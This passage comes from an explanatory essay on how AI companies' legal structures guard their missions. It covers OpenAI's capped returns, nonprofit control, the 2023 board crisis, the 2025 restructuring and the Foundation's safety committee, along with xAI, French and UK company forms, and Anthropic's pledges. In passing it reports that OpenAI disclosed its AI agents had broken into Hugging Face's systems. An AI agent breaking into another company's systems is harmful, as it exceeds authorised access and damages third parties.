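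OpenAI's clause most clearly forbids keeping the benefits of AGI for a small group. It gives less guidance on everyday decisions. The company could justify signing a military contract or offering a cheaper subscription as a step towards benefiting humanity, but it could justify the opposite decision in the same way. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, it isn't obvious that the case involves AGI, though the company's conduct certainly affects the teenager.

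OpenAI Group has one much stricter rule, which covers safety and security issues. As a condition of not opposing the restructuring, Delaware's attorney general required its directors to consider only the mission on these issues and ignore shareholders' financial interests (Delaware News, 2025). In the earlier example, the 10 that shareholders lose from a delay would not count, so even a board that gave outsiders only a fifth of their weight would have to delay.

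How much difference this rule makes depends on whether directors can still argue that the mission itself needs money, and on which decisions the rule covers. It excludes shareholders' interests but doesn't clearly exclude that argument. It applies to decisions of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, but Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in September that OpenAI had never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". Releasing a model a month early is both a commercial and a safety decision, so whoever classifies it has considerable influence over the result.

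Critics have also accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, after the nonprofit changed the wording of the mission statement it files with the tax authorities. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, reads the change as evidence that the company has chosen profit over safety (Fortune, 2026). The new wording may well reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it didn't alter what the directors must legally pursue, because the California memorandum provides that the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation stays as it was.

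### xAI's fourteen months as a benefit corporation

X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023, according to Nevada's business register (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). Musk set it up as a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to the PBC. Its purpose, as The Decoder quotes it, was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". This is vaguer than either of the clauses above. It doesn't mention AI, and the words "taken as a whole" allow good done in one place to offset harm done in another, so it is hard to think of an act it would forbid.

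On paper, Nevada partly made up for this with stricter reporting requirements. The Decoder reported that xAI would need an outsider to assess its public impact every year and would have to publish the result, neither of which Delaware requires.

xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation on 9 May 2024 through a filing with Nevada's secretary of state. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, as MediaPost points out. The change drew so little notice that xAI's lawyers were still calling it a public benefit corporation in court a year later, and it became widely known only through press reports in 2025. Some people concluded that xAI had wanted the status only for its image. That may be right, but the company didn't answer questions about its reasons, and they don't appear in the records.

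The episode shows more about how a company can drop its public purpose than about why xAI did. Anyone who searched the register could have found the filing, but xAI didn't have to convince anyone outside the company that the change was justified. OpenAI Group would find this harder because it can't amend the charter article containing its mission without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change. The PBC statute requires neither protection. OpenAI has them because a charity controlled it, which gave state officials the power to object to its restructuring. xAI had no charity above it, so officials had no such power over its decision.

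### The French société à mission

France created its own version, the *société à mission* ("company with a mission"), in 2019, and the food company Danone became the first listed company to adopt it a year later. A *société à mission* writes a purpose into its articles, together with social and environmental objectives. It normally also sets up a mission committee, separate from the board and with at least one employee on it, and hires an accredited outside verifier. The verifier checks, usually every two years, whether the company has met its objectives, and the company must publish the verifier's opinion. If the opinion is negative, a public prosecutor or anyone with an interest in the matter can ask a court to make the company stop using the title. Delaware gives outsiders neither a published opinion of this kind nor a similar right to go to court. But the French company still writes its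 own objectives, and the court can't order it to meet them. An AI developer whose objective was to publish safety tests for every model would pass by publishing them, even if it released models with alarming results.

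## Limits on what investors can take out

Neither Delaware nor France limits the profit that a company with a public purpose may pay its shareholders. A company that wants a limit has to write one into its contracts or choose a legal form that includes one. OpenAI wrote its own limit in March 2019, when it set up a for-profit subsidiary called OpenAI LP.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI (2019) announced a cap on returns to investors and employees, with anything above the cap belonging to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. As TechCrunch pointed out, someone who put in $10 million would reach it only after that investment returned $1 billion.

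Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a company that caps returns at 100 times the investment, with anything above the cap going to a nonprofit. If the investment grows 40 times, the investor receives $400 million, a superb result for a venture fund, and the nonprofit gets nothing. If it grows 250 times, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $1.5 billion. The cap therefore leaves investors' incentives unchanged across nearly every outcome they would plan for. An investor who has made 40 times their money wants more profit as much as a shareholder in any other company does.

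OpenAI justified the high cap on its first investors' returns by the risk they took, and expected to agree lower caps in later rounds. Under a hypothetical cap of 20 times, an investor whose $10 million grew to $400 million would keep $200 million and the nonprofit would get the rest. OpenAI negotiated caps with each investor separately, so it isn't clear how far they fell. Microsoft put in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, and Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times the initial investment.

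An online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the reports were right, a cap of 100 would have passed 600 within ten years, and an investor below the cap whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would never have reached it.

The nonprofit was also last in the order of payment. According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, the earliest investors and employees came first, then Microsoft with a share of profits, and the nonprofit received what remained once the caps were reached. OpenAI's own announcement confirms only the nonprofit's position. The arrangement made sense for OpenAI, which expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

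In a 2025 letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Altman explained that he wanted to drop the caps because the structure was complex and had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate. A company with strong rivals is less likely to earn profits large enough to reach a cap, so the caps would seldom have reduced investors' returns. Investors evidently cared about them anyway. Those who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 negotiated terms that would turn their money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with uncapped returns. The caps ended in October 2025, after negotiations with two state attorneys general, and every holder's claim became ordinary stock.

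### What the nonprofit received instead

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, which implies the whole company was worth about $500 billion. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in stock and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started the year with about $14 million.

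Whether this exchange was good for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. In a simplified model, the company is eventually worth V, and the capped holders together can take up to the first C of that value. Under the caps, the nonprofit gets V − C, or nothing if V is smaller than C. As a shareholder, it gets 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, which gives V = C/0.74, or about 1.35C. The table assumes that C is $1 trillion.

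| Value of the company (V) | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $0.85 trillion | Nothing | $0.22 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.78 trillion |

The stock pays the nonprofit in an ordinary success, while the old claim paid only in an extraordinary one but then paid far more. If the only possible outcomes were $0.85 trillion and $3 trillion, the old claim would be worth more on average if the larger one had a chance above about 15%. An average also doesn't reflect that the public may need the money most in the extraordinary case, since AI will probably have taken over a lot of paid work if one AI company is worth many trillions.

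This is roughly the disagreement between OpenAI and its critics. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests and gave them up for much less. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the stock. In the model, holding half of the stock would move the nonprofit's break-even point to $2 trillion, and at $3 trillion it would still do worse than under the caps.

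Nolan (2025) reported that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended the exchange by arguing that the nonprofit's stake gains value as the company succeeds. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) added that the new structure would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required. If so, V isn't the same in both columns, because a company with caps might have grown less. But a company worth $3 trillion under the caps would have to be worth $7.7 trillion without them for the nonprofit's 26% stake to match what it lost. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, an increase of 28% would be enough.

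The model simplifies in other ways. Investors with separate caps would have reached them at different times, so the nonprofit might have received something before V reached C. New capped investors would have raised C, just as new shares now shrink the Foundation's 26%. The caps OpenAI agreed with individual investors are not public, so $1 trillion is only an illustration. Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian report, describes OpenAI as seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that value, the stock is worth more than the old claim if C is $1 trillion ($325 billion against $250 billion), but less if C is $500 billion, which would make the old claim worth $750 billion.

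OpenAI answers the complaint about extraordinary success with a warrant, a contractual right to buy shares later at a set price. The Foundation gets "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the amount grows as the price rises further. A tenfold rise from the closing price means a company worth about $5 trillion, or more if it has issued new shares by then, so the warrant would add nothing to any row of the table. OpenAI doesn't say how many shares the warrant covers, and Mowshowitz objects that nobody outside can tell what "significant" means. If the company were worth $6 trillion and C were still $1 trillion, the warrant would have to be worth 57% of the company to bring the Foundation's holdings up to the value of its old claim.

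A large holding also does the public little good until the Foundation spends some of it. In October 2025 the Foundation promised $25 billion for causes such as health research but set no time frame, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It gave about $41 million that year, which is weak evidence about its spending because it received the stock only in late October. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the holdings it reported for the end of 2025.

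### The community interest company

The UK's community interest company (CIC) limits payments to investors from the first dividend onward, whereas OpenAI's cap would have affected them only after very large returns. Parliament created the form in 2004, and a regulator decides whether a company qualifies. A CIC can have private shareholders, but the dividends it pays them can't exceed 35% of the profits available for distribution. A CIC with £10 million of such profits can pay them up to £3.5 million and must keep the rest for the business or the community.

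An asset lock stops owners from getting round this limit by selling the company's property to themselves cheaply, or by closing the company and dividing what is left. A CIC must get full market value for its assets unless they go to a charity or another CIC, or otherwise benefit the community. If it closes, shareholders get back at most what the company originally received for their shares, and any surplus goes to another body with an asset lock.

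Under these rules, an investor who paid £1 million for a fifth of the CIC above could still receive £700,000 a year. But venture investors don't usually rely on dividends, because young companies reinvest their profits for years. They make their money by selling their shares in a few very successful companies, and those sales have to cover their losses on the rest. Someone who buys shares in a CIC gets limited dividends and no claim on the surplus if it closes, so they will pay much less than they would for the same business without the asset lock. A large technology company also couldn't buy the CIC and absorb its software cheaply, which removes one of the most common ways for a venture fund to cash out.

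This probably rules the form out for an AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars. An asset lock would also protect less than it seems to. It could cover a trained model and the computers that run it, but not the knowledge of staff, whom a rival can hire. The lock also allows sales at full price, so a CIC could sell a powerful model to a buyer who would use it carelessly.

### Anthropic's pledges

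Anthropic has no cap on returns and no asset lock, but in October 2026, while planning to sell shares to the public, it announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, for example if AI puts many people out of work.

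The board may, at its discretion, add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted that Anthropic hadn't disclosed the baseline or explained how it would count the rises. Suppose the company becomes ten times as valuable as the baseline. If each rise is 50% of the previous level, there are five complete rises and the board could add 10%. If each is 50% of the original baseline, there are 18 and it could add 36%.

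The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity because it allows more kinds of giving, and said that the fund wouldn't use its Anthropic stock for lobbying or political donations. The commitment is weaker than it would be with a charity, because Anthropic controls the promised shares until the fund gives them away. A charity can't hand shares it owns back to the company's investors, and a state attorney general can step in if it tries. Anthropic said it would publish more about the fund's governance, and binding terms there could strengthen the commitment.

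The founders' pledge is larger but looser. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on the company's stock market filing, the seven co-founders pledged to give 80% of their personal Anthropic equity to charitable causes. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes it as 80% of their wealth and counts six founders, but Reuters had seen the filing. The Reuters report mentions no deadline or recipient. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity that has relied on it, but it is hard to see who could sue over a promise that names no charity. The founders' main incentive to keep the pledge is probably their reputations.

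Anthropic also matches stock that employees pledge, and about half of them take part. Together with the founders' pledge and the fund's first 5%, this comes to roughly 20% of the company's shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. This figure is not directly comparable to the 26% stake that the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, already owns, because much of Anthropic's 20% depends on people honoring their pledges.

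### Sharing the gains and controlling conduct

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP that people tend to look at whether OpenAI's wealth serves a charitable purpose. He thinks it is just as important to look at whether the product itself serves humanity. A developer could give away a quarter of its profits and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon.

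Giving a mission guardian a share of the profits may make it less cautious. Suppose a hasty release would add $10 billion to OpenAI's value. The Foundation's stock would gain up to $2.6 billion, which the Foundation could spend on curing diseases, but its accounts would not record the harm to outsiders. Its directors could sincerely believe that the release served the mission. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have gained nothing from the release while the company was worth less than C, the most that investors could take out, and the full $10 billion once it was worth more. The nonprofit would have had no financial reason to rush in the early years, but a very strong one after an extraordinary success.

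The Foundation could remove this temptation by selling its stock. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation controls the board through a separate special share, so it could sell its entire 26% stake and still appoint the directors. They present this as a risk investors should know about, because whoever controlled the company would no longer lose money when its share price fell. That might be an improvement for people outside the company.

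Shares in Anthropic's fund carry no votes until someone else buys them, but employees hold special shares that carry votes on certain matters. According to thezvi, the number of these votes depends almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity, with larger pledges bringing more votes.

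## Control by a nonprofit: OpenAI

A charity usually controls a company by holding the votes that elect the company's directors. The charity's directors owe their fiduciary duty to the charity's purpose, so they must use these votes to serve that purpose even when another choice would earn more money.

Choosing directors is a slow way to influence a decision. A charity that objects to a contract can replace the directors who approved it, but the company is still bound by the contract. A charity can get closer control by managing the company itself, as OpenAI's nonprofit did from 2019 to 2025.

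### A charity takes on investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit corporation without shares. Its founding certificate, which OpenAI (2017) filed with California's charity registry, was stamped as filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's articles, quoted in Not For Private Gain, set out a charitable purpose that rules out working for "the private gain of any person".

In 2019, OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit kept the right to manage the subsidiary. The nonprofit's board could therefore make any decision for the company, from setting its budget to releasing a model. Investors could receive profits only up to a cap and could not vote for the board. They also signed an agreement that advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and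 those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

The subsidiary's operating agreement required the company to put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. As Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025, a public benefit corporation has no such rule unless its charter includes one. Microsoft, the largest investor, also had no rights to any AGI that OpenAI might build, so the nonprofit could keep AGI off the market if it thought this was better for humanity.

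### November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Three of the board's six members were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Sutskever voted for the dismissal along with the three directors who didn't work at OpenAI, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

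The board was legally free to dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority, without any investor's consent. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

The directors' duty to the mission also gave them unusual freedom to put the company at risk. In an open letter, employees complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That view was legally defensible, though it sounded outrageous to many of them, because a charity that exists to make AGI benefit humanity has no duty to preserve a particular subsidiary. However, the directors would have needed to explain carefully how humanity gained from losing the charity's most valuable asset, and they never published such an explanation.

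Altman was back within five days. Over the weekend, investors pressed for his return, and on Monday Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, so a team that moved there could have continued its work.

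None of these people could outvote the directors. But if the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no researchers and a main supplier that had become a competitor. Employees also stood to lose a planned sale of their shares. The board gave in, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

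In March 2024, OpenAI announced the results of its review, conducted by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm concluded that the nonprofit's previous board had acted within its broad discretion when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct had not required his removal. Altman, whose dismissal had already been reversed, also rejoined the board.

The board also weakened its own position by giving employees and Microsoft almost no explanation and going through two interim chief executives in three days. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If the board had published a detailed case on the first day, some employees might have taken its side. The episode is therefore strong evidence that legal control isn't enough by itself, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a board that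 prepared properly.

Under bylaws OpenAI adopted in October 2025, dismissing the chief executive requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do so. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis of the change by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

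The higher threshold would not have saved Altman in 2023, because all three directors who weren't employees voted against him. But with eight such directors, a dismissal needs six votes instead of five, so three people can block it. The other change is that the company's board now makes the decision. The Foundation can still force a dismissal by first replacing company directors who refuse, but that would take time, and in 2023 opponents of Altman's dismissal organised within five days.

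### Funding that depended on a new structure

The investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could convert their investment into debt if it did not restructure within two years, which gave OpenAI a deadline for changing the nonprofit's control.

The difference matters because lenders have a right to repayment, while shareholders get nothing back if a company fails to make money. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year, so it could not easily have repaid $6.6 billion from its own income. A further round in March 2025, worth up to $40 billion, added to the pressure because SoftBank, the Japanese group that led it, said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Keeping the old structure could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion in new investment and $6.6 billion in repayments, or $26.6 billion in total.

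OpenAI agreed to these terms with investors while the nonprofit was still in full control, so the board that was supposed to protect the structure allowed the company to attach a heavy penalty to keeping it. The directors may have thought that the mission needed the money and that no better terms were available. But once OpenAI had signed, a director who preferred the old structure would have had to explain how the company could manage without the money.

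In December 2024, OpenAI published a restructuring plan, saying that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under the plan, a public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a wealthy minority shareholder with no special say over AI.

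The plan could go ahead only if two state attorneys general, who supervise charities, did not object. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the planned conversion, and she hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the deal. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain argued in an open letter that nonprofit control was so important to OpenAI's charitable purpose that giving it up would breach the nonprofit's duty to the public.

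OpenAI reversed course on 5 May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. OpenAI also credited its discussions with the two offices. Public officials with power over charities stopped this step away from nonprofit control, the clearest case in OpenAI's history of anyone stopping such a step.

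The revised plan was still weaker than the arrangement it would replace. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a critical account of the company's letter defending the plan, argued that the nonprofit would keep the power to fire directors but lose direct ownership and day-to-day control. The new directors would also have only the ordinary duty to balance profit with purpose. The two attorneys general negotiated over such points for the next five months, and in late October 2025 they conditionally agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

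### What the memorandum gives the Foundation

The main conditions are in the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Delaware secured closely matching conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. It holds both powers through a special class of stock, Class N, separate from its 26% stake.

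Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but other shareholders can remove them too. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the company's charter lets shareholders dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be in favour. If it sold all its stock, two-thirds of the shares held by others would be enough. The Foundation would choose the replacements in either case. Even so, a director who expects to be removed for blocking a profitable product might hesitate to block it.

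The Class N stock also gives the Foundation a veto over several major changes. Without its written approval, the company can't change its stated mission, sell itself or its most important assets, issue more Class N shares, or create most kinds of new stock that could vote on directors. If a buyer offered $2 trillion for OpenAI and every other shareholder accepted, the Foundation could still refuse, and the buyer could not replace the Foundation.

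The Foundation can end this protection, because the memorandum leaves the decision to give up the Class N stock to the Foundation's own board. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a change of control, the same as for a change of mission. That allows time to object to the change but does not itself let the office block it.

The Foundation exercises its most direct power over the technology through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can't be a director of the company, but he can attend all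 its board meetings and receives everything its directors receive.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the approval right extends. The memorandum defines it partly by the committee's practice before the restructuring and by a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. OpenAI had not published that resolution two years later.

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. He said nobody had pushed back. This shows that the committee does more than approve what it receives. But OpenAI hasn't explained what caused the delays or how long they lasted, and the company might accept a short delay without complaint but resist one that meant losing a major product.

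On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission. This rule is narrower than the 2019 operating agreement, which put the mission first in everything. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where a company may gain from opposing a law that would protect the public.

Advertising in ChatGPT raises the same classification problem as the timing of a release. If the company redesigned ChatGPT to keep people talking longer and show them more advertisements, the redesign might harm some vulnerable users. The directors could consider profit if they treated the redesign as a product decision, but not if they treated it as a safety decision.

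The table compares the three arrangements, drawing partly on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the business? | The nonprofit's board | The company's own board | The company's board, which the nonprofit appoints |
| When does the mission come before profit? | Always | Never automatically | On safety and security |
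| Can the nonprofit stop a release? | Yes | No | Yes, through its safety committee |
| Does the nonprofit have a separate right to govern AGI? | Yes | Not mentioned | No |

The last row shows a loss of control that attracted less attention than the money did. Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI, so the nonprofit can no longer keep AGI from commercial use simply by declaring that OpenAI has built it. The safety committee could still block a dangerous system. It would have a weaker basis for blocking a system that was safe to use but concentrated great wealth or power in a few hands, even though that is the outcome OpenAI's purpose most clearly forbids.

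### Two boards with nearly the same members

The attorneys general presented the outcome as a success for the charity. Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). OpenAI also says the Foundation is in control. They are right about the formal powers, because no investor can appoint a director or force the Foundation to accept a sale.

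Critics have focused on who holds those powers. Transformer noted at the time that the two boards were virtually identical and the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. CalMatters, a California news organisation, asked OpenAI how it would preserve the Foundation's independence but got no reply, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

Before 2025 one board governed the whole organisation. Most directors now sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. Their duty at the Foundation is to the mission, but at the company they must also consider shareholders' returns, except on safety and security. If the company's board approves a very profitable project that the Foundation should resist, these directors have to overrule their own decision. The memorandum requires them to attend yearly training on both sets of duties, which may help a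 conscientious director notice a conflict but doesn't give directors an incentive to act on it.

The memorandum also required OpenAI to add, within a year, a second director who, like Kolter, served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI took most of that time. In July 2026 it added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both directors run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website.

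On 9 September, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a widely used method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. According to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), he also joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

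Christiano was an unusual choice for a company preparing to sell shares. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they could verify. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA* reports that he would continue advising the US government on AI but would stay out of matters involving OpenAI and evaluations of models.

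*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under the agreement, calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move. The appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The motive matters less than whether Christiano can influence decisions, and having a member who is publicly worried about OpenAI probably makes the safety committee more independent.

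California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, that could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not. Delaware's version only requires two directors who don't sit on the company's board, and he clearly qualifies as one. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

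The Foundation's board now has 11 members, and nine of them, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, can raise concerns but can't remove company directors by themselves. If a simple majority of the Foundation's board is enough to remove a director, they would need four more votes, all from people who also sit on the company's board.

Not For Private Gain concludes from the overlap that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's powers protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft and do little for the public. Nobody can vote them out or buy the company over their objections. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk, and such rights can be written in the same terms whether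 they are meant to keep out a hostile buyer or to protect a mission.

The Foundation may also lack the staff to oversee the company. The memorandum entitles it to any people, research and computing tools from the company that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. This is one of the strongest terms in the agreement, because part-time directors can't supervise a company of thousands of people without help. Yet in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff for overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. It also had no chief executive.

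Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the company does conduct. But "grantmaking organization" is a strange description of a body that can halt any model the company makes. If the chair thinks of the Foundation mainly as a giver of grants, he is less likely to ask for the staff it needs to oversee those models.

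Alexandra Andhov, a scholar of company law, and her colleagues see a safeguard weakened at each stage of this history. The completed structures fit that description. OpenAI had no investors in 2015. From 2019 it had investors, but the mission came first in everything. Since 2025 the mission has come first only on safety and security. The pattern is less clear if we include the December 2024 plan, because the attorneys general restored most of what that plan would have removed. They also put duties in writing that outsiders can now check, such as the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director. Not For Private Gain considers the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

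### The word "safely"

Alnoor Ebrahim accuses OpenAI of choosing profit over safety because he found that it had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax forms. In the earlier form, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the form for 2024, its mission was only "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

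The new sentence also omits the promise about financial return, arguably the more revealing change. OpenAI had just taken billions of dollars from investors who expected a return, which made the old promise harder to defend.

The change didn't alter the directors' legal duties, but employees are more likely to know a company's mission statement than its charter. If managers stop using the word "safely" when they explain what OpenAI is for, employees may reasonably conclude that safety matters less than it did.

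### The postponed listing

OpenAI restructured largely so that it could raise money as other companies do. Its next step was to be an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public, but the IPO had not happened as of early December 2026.

The reasons OpenAI and the press have given for delaying its IPO have changed over the year. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was considering waiting in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation. By July the company had filed its first paperwork. In September it ruled out a listing in 2026, and *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) described the decision as giving priority to safety. That explanation is plausible, since OpenAI was then dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, but a delay had been under discussion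 for financial reasons before the attack.

Money has since become a larger problem for OpenAI. *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan, 2026) quoted Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying in November that the company would go public "when we feel is the right time". On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the listing was now expected in the first half of 2027. OpenAI was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors had shown less interest than it hoped.

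OpenAI's sales have also disappointed. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. OpenAI has about $750 billion in computing commitments to meet by the end of the decade, but it said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. It therefore doesn't need new investors immediately and could refuse terms that weakened the Foundation, though refusing would be harder after a few more bad quarters.

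A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because new shareholders would buy ordinary stock and the Foundation would keep its Class N shares. The listing might even need the Foundation's approval, depending on what votes the new shares carried. Aguilar and Bracy want the US securities regulator to make OpenAI explain these arrangements fully before it sells any shares. They say no charity of this kind has ever taken a company it controls public, and they worry that investors will be surprised that the people in charge must sometimes ignore the share price.

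Not For Private Gain has the opposite worry, that the Foundation will lose some of its power in a listing. It has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's approval right will both survive. The Class N rights are in the company's charter, which the company can't change to the Foundation's disadvantage without the Foundation's consent. The committee's approval right depends on a contract between the Foundation and the company. If they make an important change to the contract, they must promptly send the new version to California's attorney general, but they don't have to publish it.

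## Control by a trust: Anthropic

Anthropic has already completed the kind of stock market listing that OpenAI has postponed. Its mission is protected by a trust rather than a charity. In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it for someone else's benefit or, less commonly, for a purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, holds a special class of Anthropic stock for the purpose of keeping the company to its mission. The stock pays nothing, but it lets the trustees elect directors.

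### The trust in its first form

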